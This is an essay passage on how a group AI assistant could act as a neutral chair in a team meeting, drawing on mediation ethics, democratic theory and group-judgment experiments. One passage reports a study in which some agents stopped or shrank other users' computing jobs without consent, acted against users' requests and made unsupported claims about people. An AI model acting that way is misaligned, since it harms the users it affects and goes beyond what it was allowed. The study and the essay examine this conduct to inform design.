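Self-determination is hard to apply to a manager's meeting. In mediation, each party has a veto because a settlement requires everyone's agreement. The tester has no veto over a Friday release, and an assistant that waited for his free agreement would take the decision away from the manager. The duty to be impartial is easier to apply, because the manager can still decide after everyone has had a fair hearing.

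People at a company or university can consult an organizational ombuds in confidence about problems at work. The employer pays the ombuds, who must still help people in conflict with that employer. The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) shows the existing standards alongside proposed changes. In both versions, the ombuds reports to the top of the organization, stays out of disciplinary procedures and keeps no permanent records that identify people. The ombuds promotes fair processes but does not advocate for anyone. The association asked members for final comments on its *Final Draft of the Standards of Practice and Compendium* (2026) by July 16, before putting the text to its board.

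The ombuds can therefore promise confidentiality with some credibility. In *Resolution 503* (2026), the American Bar Association urged every state to adopt an act protecting what people tell an ombuds. By contrast, what the developer types to a group assistant normally ends up in a log that her employer controls.

### Three meanings of neutrality

People use "neutral" for three attitudes, and someone can hold one without the others. Neutrality about content means taking no side on the question under discussion. Impartiality between people means holding everyone to the same standards. Indifference to outcomes means not caring which result the discussion produces, or whether it produces one.

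A facilitator can be neutral about content but still favor some people over others, for example by never mentioning the release date but letting the senior engineer finish every sentence and cutting off the designer. The chair of a small board can do the reverse by arguing openly for a Friday release while giving opponents as much time as supporters.

A facilitator can also be neutral about content while caring a good deal about the outcome. Suppose she has no view on Friday but won't let the team close the item until she has asked about known faults, because she wants an informed decision. She knows her question makes a delay more likely, but she hasn't sided with delay, since she would be just as content with Friday if the team heard about the login fault and judged it minor.

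A facilitator who is neutral about content can also have less admirable preferences. If her reputation depends on finishing on time, she doesn't care which date the group picks, but she wants a quick decision, and the quickest one is often whatever the manager proposed at the start. The Model Standards bar mediators from tying their fee to the result or the size of a settlement for much the same reason. A company that judges its assistant by how many meetings end early with a recorded decision would give the designers the same incentive to favor quick decisions.

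Process neutrality means managing how a discussion runs without taking a side on its substance. Whoever runs the discussion can care about the outcome, but their reasons for intervening must hold whichever side benefits.

Even then, the interventions won't affect everyone equally. Mayer (2012), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality*, writes that parties expect a mediator to stop one of them from dominating and to let each explain their concerns. When one party is stronger, doing either helps the weaker party at the stronger one's expense. Mediators sometimes defend this by saying that everyone gains in the end, but Mayer, a mediator himself, concedes that the stronger party would sometimes do better with a more passive mediator. The manager might reasonably complain that an assistant that asks for objections puts them at the same disadvantage.

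### Should a mediator answer for the result?

In 1981 Lawrence Susskind, a planning professor at MIT, and Joseph Stulberg, who taught at Baruch College in New York, disagreed about how far a mediator's responsibility goes. Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, began by contrasting labor disputes with environmental ones. A union and an employer both take part in the mediation and will negotiate again in a few years, so a mediator can leave the result to them. A dispute about a dam also affects people who are absent, including some who aren't born yet, and the damage may be irreversible.

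Susskind concluded that environmental mediators should consider people without a representative, gains that the parties have missed, long-term side effects and the precedents a settlement sets. They might have to strengthen a weaker party's ability to negotiate. They should probably stay out of a dispute if power is so unequal that no mutually acceptable agreement is likely.

One of his cases was the Foothills water project near Denver, where Congressman Tim Wirth mediated. Local environmental groups joined only after the main parties had settled the basic points. The area's water users, who might face severe shortages later, had no chance to choose a representative.

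In *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, Stulberg (1981) replied that a person who is responsible for results may do useful work but isn't a mediator. Wirth had publicly backed one party's position beforehand and had the political power to hurt anyone who refused to cooperate. Stulberg argued that a group would hardly admit to him that its members were divided, or reveal what other terms it might accept. It would also have reason to suspect how he ran the process, for example if he scheduled meetings for times when the objectors couldn't come.

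Stulberg also doubted that anyone could do the job Susskind described. To be sure the parties had missed no gains, a mediator would have to forecast jobs, taxes, population and much else under every possible settlement. And nobody had authorized the mediator to impose the best outcome on people who preferred another. Stulberg called this, at its most benign, an invitation to philosopher-kings.

He thought a mediator could refuse to go along with some agreements. If an employer and a union agreed on a racially discriminatory hiring policy, the mediator should press them on whether it was lawful and whether they could defend it as a general principle. If they persisted, the mediator could withdraw, acting as an individual with a conscience and no longer as a mediator.

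Susskind could answer that a mediator only needs to announce these commitments at the start. Stulberg accepted that nothing would be wrong with that. But the parties would then have something closer to an expert adviser, and they would need to know the adviser's rules, such as whether the adviser could bring in outsiders or criticize the result in public.

Stulberg's objections to taking responsibility for results are mostly persuasive for a group assistant. The manager has less reason to share what she knows about the contract if she expects the assistant to push for a delay. Susskind also asked how the people affected by a mediator's actions could "chastise, sue, or fire" that mediator. The developer, unlike the company, can't get rid of the assistant.

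Susskind is more convincing about people who aren't in the room. If the team releases on Friday, customers with older phones won't be able to log in, and none of them is at the meeting. Stulberg's mediator would raise the interests of outsiders who could block an agreement, which doesn't help these few customers because they can't block one. An assistant can ask what will happen to them without recommending a release date.

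Susskind and Stulberg disagree less about helping the weaker participants than their argument suggests. Stulberg rejected the idea that a neutral mediator is passive. His mediator explains each side's constraints to the other and translates their demands. If a man insists that the "young hoodlum" next door not play his stereo between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., the mediator presents this as an offer to let him play it from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. An assistant could similarly help the developer turn "this isn't ready" into "login fails on older phones".

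Mayer recalls that both held much the same positions when they debated again in 2011. Mayer thinks mediators cannot guarantee fair results but always alter the balance of power, so they should be open about how they do it. Stulberg (2012) notes that Susskind has avoided the word "neutral", instead calling the mediator the "n+1", the one person added to n participants. Yet the Massachusetts Bar Association's *Just How Important Is Neutrality in Mediation* describes a later speech in which Susskind urged mediators to guard their neutrality with "absolute diligence" and avoid political activism.

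### The advantage of the first story

Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin argued in *Practice and Paradox* (1991), after studying recordings of community mediations, that even a mediator who never tries to influence the result may favor one side. When each party speaks in turn without interruption, whoever goes first decides what the dispute is about and who is to blame, even though the procedure looks fair. If a woman begins by describing months of harassment by her neighbor, he has to use his turn to defend himself, and his own account, that she has been banging on the wall every night, sounds like an excuse. If the mediator treats them both alike from then on, the neighbor is still the accused.

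Cobb and Rifkin interpreted what people said and didn't assign the first turn at random. The person with the complaint usually starts, and some complainants do well because they are right. So the recordings can't show how much of the advantage comes from speaking first.

Still, it could happen in the software meeting. The manager opens with "We release on Friday unless something is badly broken," so the developer has to prove that a login fault on older phones is bad enough to delay the release. An assistant that writes "Friday release: any blockers?" in its halfway recap repeats the manager's version of the question, even though the note is accurate. A more neutral note would be "Options: release on Friday, or fix the login page first."

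Cobb and Rifkin wanted mediators to help each party tell a story that doesn't begin with their own guilt. The family therapist Ivan Boszormenyi-Nagy had developed a similar practice, which he called multidirected partiality. The therapist takes each family member's side in turn, so that each has had someone try to see the matter their way. An assistant could set out the best case for Friday, then the best case for waiting, and ask the team to correct both. It shouldn't do this automatically, because if nobody has a reason to wait, it would be inventing a disagreement.

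### When the sponsor pays

Taking each side in turn is harder when one side pays, and in a workplace the employer pays for everything. Susskind thought it best for all parties to share a mediator's fee equally, but many couldn't afford to. The Model Standards allow mediators to accept unequal payments as long as these don't affect their impartiality.

Facilitators call the person who commissions and pays for their work the sponsor. *A Credo for Facilitators* says that a facilitator's ultimate allegiance is to the group, no matter who pays, and warns against lending legitimacy to "done deals". The International Association of Facilitators counts both the group and whoever hires the facilitator on its behalf as clients. It advises facilitators to reconcile any new direction the group wants to take with the original purpose, which is sensible but doesn't settle what to do when the two can't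 be reconciled.

Facilitators try to prevent such conflicts by contracting, which means agreeing on the terms of the job before it begins. They first ask the sponsor whether the decision is still open, what the sponsor will hear afterwards, and whether the group may change the agenda. For example, a facilitator hired to lead a discussion of the release date needs to find out at this stage if the manager has already promised a customer Friday. The facilitator can then narrow the topic to releasing safely on Friday, or turn the job down.

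The group also has to accept the terms. Roger Schwarz, in *The Skilled Facilitator* (1994), defines a facilitator as someone who is acceptable to all members, neutral on the substance and without authority to make decisions. Contracting is least reliable at establishing acceptance, because employees will nearly always say yes when their manager asks whether they are happy with the facilitator.

An assistant starts working when someone clicks a button, so there is usually no such conversation. Designers could require a short one. When the manager switches the assistant on, it could ask her whether the decision is still open and who will be able to read what people tell it, then post her answers for everyone. She might find it awkward to write that she has already decided, but the team would know before spending half an hour on the question.

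Mayer describes a mediator who often gets work from a large law firm and now has a case between that firm's client and the client of a small firm that will probably never call again. The mediator would lose much more work by upsetting the large firm than the small one. An AI company has a similar reason to avoid annoying managers, because it sells its assistant to employers and seldom to the developer.

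### Secretary, chair or advocate

These professions suggest three roles for a group assistant, and people need to know which one it has.

As the host's secretary, the assistant works for the manager, keeping her agenda, taking notes and reminding her of the time. This is a respectable job if everyone knows about it. The assistant should disclose that it works for her, what it records, whether she sees more than the others, and whether she can read what people ask it privately. It shouldn't invite anyone to confide in it.

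As a neutral chair, the assistant serves the whole group and applies the same procedure to everyone. It should disclose who wrote that procedure, who can override it and when the assistant will step in. If the company has told it to keep meetings short, it should say so. When it supplies a fact that could affect the decision, it should make clear that it has briefly stopped chairing, as a facilitator would.

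Calling an assistant neutral when it works for the host would be worse than giving it no label, because people tell a neutral party more and check less of what it tells them. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* explains that people rely more on a mediator because the mediator is neutral, so a lawyer who mediates may not exaggerate in the ways that ethics rules tolerate in an advocate. The lawyer must also make sure the parties understand the mediator's role.

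As an advocate for the weaker party, the assistant would help the developer argue her case and return to it if the others passed over it. It needs her consent first, and it should disclose whom it represents and that its summaries favor her side. But the disclosure could harm her, because the whole team would learn that she needs protection from her manager. The assistant also has to work out who the weaker party is, which may be the manager if she is in her first week and everyone defers to the senior engineer.

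An assistant that coached members privately would avoid much of this. Mayer counts coaching and advising among the most valuable work people in the field have done. The assistant could help any member prepare a point on request and then leave them to make it, and everyone would know that the others could get the same help. The coach should be separate from whatever writes the official notes. The Model Standards set a comparable rule for mediators, who may not take on a second role in a dispute without the parties' consent.

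If the manager switched the assistant on by herself, the honest default is to call it a secretary. It becomes a neutral chair only if she, or someone above her, accepts rules that also apply to her. Disclosure alone may not be enough for that role. The UK's Civil Mediation Council has drafted a code that allows mediators to use digital tools only with a clear purpose, proper safeguards and the participants' consent, according to Mondaq's *Civil Mediation Council consults on draft code of professional practice for mediators*.

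### An agent for each member

Another way to avoid divided loyalty is to give each of the five their own AI agent, as each side in a lawsuit has its own lawyer. The developer's agent would work for her alone and could argue her point without anyone suspecting it of serving the manager.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when agents with different users share a scarce resource. Its 77 scenarios involved a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. Each scenario compared a single agent serving everybody, called a coordinator, with a team in which each agent served one user. Teams did worse in all four settings, even when the agents could message one another. With the computing budget, teams running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator achieved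 64%.

The group orders and bookings are closest to the developer's problem. One user makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of a medication schedule, and the researchers check whether the final order or booking respects it. The coordinator respected the request about twice as often as the teams did. The user's agent nearly always passed the request on to the agent that placed the order (in 94–99% of cases), but that agent had it in view when it committed in only 47–67% of cases.

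Agents loyal to one user sometimes treated the others badly. In most of the group orders and bookings, at least one agent made a change that went against the request. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs. When sharing the computing budget, OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

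Better procedures helped a great deal. The researchers reran failed group orders and bookings, blocking the final step until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then respected the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. At the clinic, teams with stricter instructions about booking urgent patients did better than a coordinator without those instructions. Separate agents can therefore succeed, but they need rules that somebody sets for all of them.

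Paliskara and colleagues studied shared resources, not meetings, and none of their users was another's boss. In the software team, the agents would also have to deal with rank. If the company paid for a stronger model for the manager than for the developer, the agents would widen the gap between them. If the developer's agent objected to Friday, everyone would know that the objection was the developer's.

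A more promising arrangement would combine private help for each member with one neutral chair. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no user of its own to the teams sharing a computing budget, and told it to rank jobs by value. With this agent, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. The software team's chair would instead need to be told to make sure the manager had heard every objection before she decided. The rule that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages would suit that job well.

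## Equal voice, or voice weighted by expertise and stake

A neutral chair treats everyone alike, but that could mean giving them equal minutes, equal chances to speak, an equal hearing or equal votes. Each would change the software team's meeting differently. Unequal treatment could also be justified, because the senior engineer knows the code best and the tester may have to work all weekend if the release goes wrong.

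### What to equalize

Airtime is the easiest thing on that list for software to measure. If all five members had six minutes, the manager would lose ten of her sixteen and the developer would have to fill five more. The developer needs perhaps 20 seconds to describe the login fault, so she would spend most of her extra time padding, while the manager might run out of time to explain the penalty in the contract. Some members also don't want an equal share.

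Equal opportunity to speak means that each person decides how much to say. The team already has this formally, since nobody forbade the developer to talk, but the opportunity is worth little if the gaps between turns are too short for someone working in a second language, or if an objection that is safe for the senior engineer could lose a new hire her manager's goodwill. An assistant could help with the first problem by pausing the discussion before each item closes and reading out points that people have typed, but it can do much less about the new hire's risk.

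Equal consideration means that the group judges a point by the same standards whoever makes it. One test is to imagine that the senior engineer had reported the login fault. If the team would have asked him how many customers use older phones, it should have asked the developer too. Equal consideration doesn't require equal discussion time, because a fault that locks customers out deserves more time than the color of a button. Equal consideration comes closest to what people want when they ask for a voice, but it is hard to observe. An assistant can check whether anyone replied to a point, but a reply like "right, next item" doesn't show that the group considered it.

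Equal votes would take the decision away from the manager, although an advisory poll would not. Suppose the assistant runs a poll before the group has heard about the fault. The developer has a fifth of the votes, far more than her 3% of the airtime, but she loses four to one. She would have done better if the group had heard her explain the fault, even without a vote.

### The case for equality

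Philosophers have mostly discussed equal voice among citizens, who have to live under the same laws. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that a society should treat its members as equals in a way they can see for themselves, which he calls public equality. People make mistakes, disagree about what fairness requires, and tend to confuse their own interests with everyone's. If a few people decide for the rest, the rest have good reason to suspect this bias, even if the few mean well. Christiano concludes that people can see they are treated as equals only if they have an equal say.

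The manager could easily make the mistake he describes. She may sincerely believe that Friday suits the whole team because it suits her, and the others can't tell whether she has thought about their weekend unless they get a chance to correct her.

Christiano acknowledges that his argument depends on people having roughly equal stakes. He applies it to what he calls a common world, where people's interests are so entangled that each person has about as much at stake in the shared arrangements as anyone else. This reasonably describes a country over decades of lawmaking, but not obviously one software release.

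Niko Kolodny, in *Rule Over None II* (2014), bases democracy on social equality, meaning that nobody stands above or below anybody else. A servant can object to being under a master even if the master decides wisely. If all citizens have the same opportunity to influence political decisions, none of them is subordinate to another. Unlike the other arguments, this explains why the developer may resent that one person can end her contribution with three words, even if she agrees that Friday is the right day.

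But deciding by coin toss would also put nobody above anybody, since nobody would have any influence on the result. Social equality explains why the manager shouldn't have more influence than the developer, but we need another argument for giving either of them any influence at all.

Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders thought that an equal right to speak was not enough. In *Communication and the Other* (1996), Young wrote that formal discussion favors people who are assertive, orderly and dispassionate, a manner that some people learn at school or in their profession and others never learn. She wanted groups to take greetings, rhetoric and stories as seriously as arguments. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she distinguished external exclusion, which keeps people out of a discussion, from internal exclusion, which lets them in but ignores or patronizes them and can be as minor as answering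 a comment with "Right, next item."

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Sanders drew on jury research and argued that some people are listened to more attentively than others whatever the quality of their reasons, so asking citizens to deliberate more could further advantage those who already do well in discussion. She proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to present it as an argument about the common good. For example, the developer could say "I couldn't log in on my old phone" without taking a position on the release date.

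Listeners still have to decide what such a story proves, since the problem might be limited to one broken phone. Good storytellers also have an advantage over bad ones. The way a discussion is run may matter more than Sanders allowed. Alice Siu's *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (2017) examined deliberative polls, in which randomly selected citizens discuss policy in small groups with trained moderators and balanced briefing materials. Siu found that participants' opinions did not regularly move toward those of the more privileged members. This is encouraging for an assistant that moderates, although deliberative polls bring together strangers who, unlike some colleagues, don't decide each other's pay.

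### The case for proportion

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it, rather than equal power. A person's stake is how much the choice of option affects their interests, which include health, freedom and other parts of a good life as well as money. Feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to give someone a stake. On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are equal, as they roughly are in a national election.

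They accept Christiano's premise that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration, but think it implies that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. When stakes differ, equal votes let a majority that hardly cares about the outcome impose a heavy loss on a minority.

They support this with a short theorem. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well option $x$ serves person $i$'s interests, and let $f$ be a function that can give extra weight to people who are badly off. In a vote between $x$ and $y$, each person's vote has the weight

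$$w_i = |f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|$$

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the winner is the option with the larger total of $f(I_i)$. The votes for $x$ add up to what its supporters would gain from it, and the votes for $y$ add up to what its supporters would lose if $x$ won. So $x$ wins only if the gains exceed the losses.

Suppose a team is choosing between a Friday and a Monday release. The manager, the senior engineer and the designer each prefer Friday by 1 unit. The tester and the developer are on call that weekend, and each prefers Monday by 2 units. Friday wins three to two if votes are equal, but loses four to three if they are weighted by stake. These weights apply only to this pair of options, since the tester might care a great deal about Friday versus Monday and not at all about Monday versus Tuesday.

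Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people should still vote when their stakes are already known, because we can know how much a person has to gain or lose without knowing which option they prefer. The company knows who is on call, but it may not know that the tester would be glad of the overtime pay.

Stakes are hard to measure, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey present their principle as a guide rather than an exact formula. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their stakes if doing so gained them votes. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, argue that a person's weight should depend only on how much the decision affects that person. But on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version, the tester's lost weekend could count for more if he were already worse off than his colleagues.

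The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It would give a say to customers with older phones, who could not log in after the software team's Friday release. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) showed that the principle is hard to apply, because the people a decision affects depend on which options the group considers, and the group can't know those options before it knows who belongs to it. Goodin thought that the principle, taken literally, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. The software team can't invite every customer, but an assistant can ask who outside the group will notice the change.

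John Stuart Mill wanted more competent people to have more voting power. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he proposed extra votes for educated people, though never so many that they could outvote everyone else in their own interest. In an 1859 pamphlet, he had suggested one vote for an unskilled laborer, two for a skilled one, perhaps three for a foreman, and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. He treated people's jobs, including whether they supervised others, as evidence of their judgment.

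Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject Mill's scheme. They argue that expertise helps a person judge whether a plan will work, but doesn't make that person understand other people's interests or want to advance them. David Estlund raises a similar objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008) when he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The senior engineer can predict whether the new version will crash without knowing how much the tester values a free Saturday.

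Experts may still have more influence on the discussion. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider unequal influence legitimate when it comes from reasons that others have heard and accepted on reflection. They count charisma, reputation, manipulation, threats and bribes as illegitimate sources. So the manager's influence is legitimate when she explains the penalty in the contract and the others find her reason persuasive. When the designer backs down because the senior engineer frowned, the engineer has given no reason that anyone could accept or reject. An assistant could ask the engineer what worries him.

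In an earlier book, *The Rule of the Many*, Christiano suggested giving options an equal voice in deliberation. An assistant could do this more easily than it could give people an equal voice. Even if four of the five favor Friday, it can make sure the team spends some time on the case for waiting.

### Citizens and employees

Robert Dahl argued in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it must also be justified in governing companies, because both make binding decisions for the people in them. The usual reply is that employees choose to join a company and may leave. Their employer also controls much less of their lives than a government does, and elected governments can regulate employers. Kolodny thinks such limits can make a boss's power less objectionable.

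Brighouse and Fleurbaey call it naive to defend authoritarian management by arguing that workers can quit, given how much most of them would lose by quitting. They also say that leaving conveys very little information. If the developer resigned, the manager would learn that she was unhappy but not that login fails on older phones. They add that people in small groups can rarely speak anonymously, and that being able to leave makes it safer to speak. If they are right, the team is likely to hear least from whoever would find it hardest to get another job.

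The arguments for equal votes are much weaker in a company than in a state, because the manager is responsible for the release and the company has given her the decision. The arguments for equal consideration carry over better. Managers confuse their own interests with everyone's at least as easily as politicians do, and what Young calls internal exclusion, where people are present but not taken seriously, can happen even in a small meeting.

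Brighouse and Fleurbaey also make an exception for groups whose members all want the same thing and differ only in what they know, which may give more power to the better informed. The release decision partly fits this exception. All five want software that works, and some of them are probably better judges of whether it does, but they want different things when deciding who gives up a weekend.

### The best weights for a shared goal

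If a group shares a goal, how much each vote should count can be calculated exactly. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1982) studied people who have the same goal but differ in how well they identify the right choice. One of their examples is a company run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments.

The group faces a yes-or-no question such as "Is the software ready?" Both answers are equally likely beforehand, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Person $i$ gives the right answer with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. A "yes" from that person multiplies the odds that the software is ready by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and a "no" divides the odds by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the group should add up the votes with the weights

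$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and choose the side with the larger total. Someone who is right half the time has a weight of zero. Someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so the group should count that person's "yes" as a "no".

Suppose the senior engineer is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time. His weight is $\ln 9 = 2.20$. Each of the others has a weight of $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$, or 1.62 for all four. He outweighs them even when they all disagree with him, so the best rule is to do what he says. The team is then right 90% of the time, compared with 78.6% if it takes a majority vote with equal weights.

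If the team is mistaken about him and he is right only 60% of the time, like everyone else, following him is worse than an equal majority vote, which is right 68.3% of the time. So the team gains about 11 percentage points from deferring to a real expert and loses about 8 from deferring to a false one. If those are the only two possibilities, deferring is the better choice when the chance that he is a real expert is above roughly 42%.

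That threshold is lower than a critic of hierarchy might expect. But the choice is seldom between one person deciding alone and everyone counting equally. With the other four at 60%, the best rule depends on the fifth member's accuracy as follows:

| Fifth member's accuracy | Best rule |
|---|---|
| 50% to 69% | Equal majority |
| 69% to 84% | The fifth member prevails unless all four others disagree |
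| Above 84% | The fifth member decides alone |

The gaps between members therefore have to be fairly large before equal votes stop being the best rule. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the general conditions under which a simple majority matches a weighted majority. In the middle band, an assistant could usefully point out that everyone except the expert has doubts.

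The two possible mistakes are rarely equally bad. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* covers a decision maker who, much like the manager, consults several advisers and considers one kind of error worse than the other. If a broken release would be three times as bad as a needless delay, and each of the five members is right 60% of the time, she should release only when at least four of them favor it.

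Independence is the assumption that rank is most likely to violate. If five people each have a 60% chance of being right and all independently say yes, they are right about 88% of the time. If four of them are repeating what the manager said first, the group has made only one judgment, so it is right 60% of the time. In both cases, the meeting looks the same and the notes show a unanimous decision.

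These weights apply to votes, not to who should be heard. The formula treats each person's accuracy as fixed, but accuracy depends on what people know when they vote. The senior engineer may be right nine times out of ten and still be wrong on Friday because nobody has told him about the login page. The developer's small weight is no reason to skip her 20-second report, since it could correct the vote that counts most. The person with the largest weight may have nothing to add and need no time to speak.

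### How people weigh each other in experiments

In an ordinary meeting, people say how sure they are, and the others take that into account. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested how well this works in *Optimally interacting minds*. Two people watched the same pair of very brief displays, and each privately decided which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. When they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. Pairs did better than their better member alone when the partners were similarly good at the task, but worse when one partner was much worse than the other.

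A simple model fits both results. Bahrami and colleagues assume that each person conveys a single quantity, confidence, which mixes how strong the evidence looked with how reliable that person's perception is. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two people's sensitivities, meaning how well each detects small differences, the pair's sensitivity is

$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Two equally good partners together are about 1.41 times as sensitive as either alone. If the weaker partner has only a quarter of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair is about 88% as sensitive as the stronger partner alone. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, put the break-even point at roughly 40% of the stronger partner's sensitivity. A listener who hears "I'm fairly sure" can't tell from those words how reliable the speaker's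 confidence is. If the partners could convey evidence and reliability separately, the pair's sensitivity would reach $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the partners' individual sensitivities, and the pair would never do worse than its better member.

In the 2012 experiments, 30 men in Denmark did the task while talking freely, and another 30 showed their confidence on an on-screen scale. With the scale, a weak partner no longer lowered the pair's performance, according to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*. But well-matched partners gained less from the scale than from conversation.

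Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who never met and took the more confident answer from each pair. This was more accurate than relying on the better individual, except on questions that most people got wrong. On those it did worse, because people felt surest of the popular answer. *Does interaction matter?* found that this method matched real discussion when partners were about equally reliable, but was less accurate when they weren't.

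Ali Mahmoodi and colleagues measured how much weight people give each other's opinions in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (2015). In Denmark, Iran and China, 98 men did a similar visual task in pairs, 256 times per pair. When partners disagreed, one of them, picked at random by the computer, saw both answers and confidence ratings and made the final decision. According to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), the better partner was right in about 70% of disagreements, and so should have given way about 30% of the time, but gave way more than 40% of the time. The weaker partner should have given way about 70% of the time but did so only about half the time.

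The bias persisted when the researchers showed participants how well each was doing, secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner, or paid for correct answers. They found no significant differences between the countries. University College London called the bias a universal human trait in its announcement, but 49 pairs of men looking at patches on a screen are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

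This result seems to conflict with Moore's experiment, in which women gave way more often to a supposed Stanford student than to a supposed high-school student. But Moore's participants knew their partner's status and not their skill, while Mahmoodi's had evidence of skill and no difference in status. People may give too much weight to status and too little to a track record. If so, an assistant that reduced the influence of rank would correct the first error, but if it also presented everybody's opinion as equally informed, it would lead people to give track records even less weight.

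Designers often suggest that an assistant collect private votes before the discussion, so that nobody copies the boss. But Hertz, Romand-Monnier and colleagues (2016), in *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, found that pairs who committed to private answers first gave the less reliable partner too much credit. When pairs talked straight away, the more reliable partner rightly dominated the joint decision. Neither partner was the other's boss, though, whereas in the software team the person who dominates an open discussion may be the one with the power to punish.

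Talking also seems to help people avoid being misled by confidence. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, paired 210 people for general knowledge tests after measuring how confident each tended to be across different tasks. This trait correlates somewhat with ability but is distinct from it. Pairs with at least one habitually confident member improved more when they discussed the questions than when they only saw each other's answers and confidence ratings. Pairs of unconfident people improved equally either way. Having an assistant display each person's vote and confidence score would therefore be a poor substitute for asking people to explain their answers.

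### Does rank track competence?

The manager's rank would be a good reason to give her more weight if companies promoted people for judging this kind of question well. Groups are not good at spotting competence on their own. In *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, Anderson and Kilduff (2009) found that fellow group members, outside observers and research staff all rated people with dominant personalities, who tend to behave assertively and forcefully, as more competent, even after the researchers accounted for actual ability.

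The first study put 68 students into 17 groups of four. In a later exercise, groups solved math problems. The students who spoke most got credit for being the smartest even when they gave more wrong answers than quieter members, according to Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts*, and the leaders' scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, were no better than average for their groups. In Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, Anderson says that the most dominant quarter gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36%, although the two were equally competent. On 94% of the problems, the group's final answer was the first one anyone proposed.

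These students had just met, and dominance is a personality trait, not a rank. Companies have years to learn who is good at what. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue examined sales staff at 131 companies in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019). The best sellers were more likely to become managers, so rank did reflect skill at the old job, but among those promoted, the better sellers tended to make worse managers. The software team's manager may have been an excellent programmer five years ago. That is weak evidence that the manager is right about today's login page, but better evidence that the manager is right about whether the team can repair a bad release quickly.

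Research on whole teams gives little support to hierarchy in general. A review by Greer and colleagues found that hierarchy slightly harmed team performance on average, and that greater conflict explained the harm. The correlation between hierarchy and performance was −0.08, so hierarchy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how well teams do. It did more harm in teams whose members had different skills, where one might expect it to help most because somebody has to combine those skills. It was more useful when the task was ambiguous. Greer and colleagues did not find that hierarchy improved coordination, the benefit its defenders usually claim.

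This means that an assistant shouldn't infer from a job title that someone is right 90% of the time, though it doesn't show that any particular manager is a poor judge. A better reason to let the manager decide is that she is accountable for the result.

### What an assistant could know

An assistant would need to know how accurate each person is on this kind of question to weight the team's opinions properly. The review *Making better decisions in groups* notes that people find it hard to assess each other's ability without earlier dealings or immediate feedback, and an assistant has the same problem. The assistant could ask everyone before each release whether serious faults will appear, then record who was right. If the team releases every two weeks, that gives ten results in about five months.

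Ten results are too few to show who is an expert. A person who is right 60% of the time has a 17% chance of getting at least eight out of ten by luck. With four such people on the team, there is about a 52% chance that at least one will look like an expert. The record also has gaps, because a team that postpones a release may never find out whether Friday would have gone well. And a score for predicting faults doesn't measure how well someone can judge whether customers will like the new design.

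An assistant without a record would have to guess from the fluency, assurance and job titles in the transcript, the same signals that mislead people. If it used those guesses to decide whose points to put first in the notes, the developer could lose influence through a ranking she never saw and couldn't contest.

Stakes are easier to learn about than expertise because some of them can be checked. The assistant may have access to the on-call schedule, and it can ask who will have to deal with a failed release. People can exaggerate, but colleagues can challenge a claim about who works on Saturday far more easily than one about who has good judgment. The assistant will still miss private stakes, such as the tester's plan to visit a sick parent.

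Brighouse and Fleurbaey would vary people's power by their moral competence, the ability to recognize and promote their own and others' interests, only where there is a publicly defensible way to measure it. Above a basic threshold they would treat everyone the same, partly because an official low rating is humiliating. An assistant in a small team could follow a similar policy by giving everyone the same chance to raise a point and judging every point by whether someone has answered it. The assistant can add what it knows about stakes, such as "the tester and the developer are on call this weekend". It should leave judgments of expertise to the team and ask anyone who claims expertise to explain their reasons.

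## Chosen silence, imposed silence and paternalism

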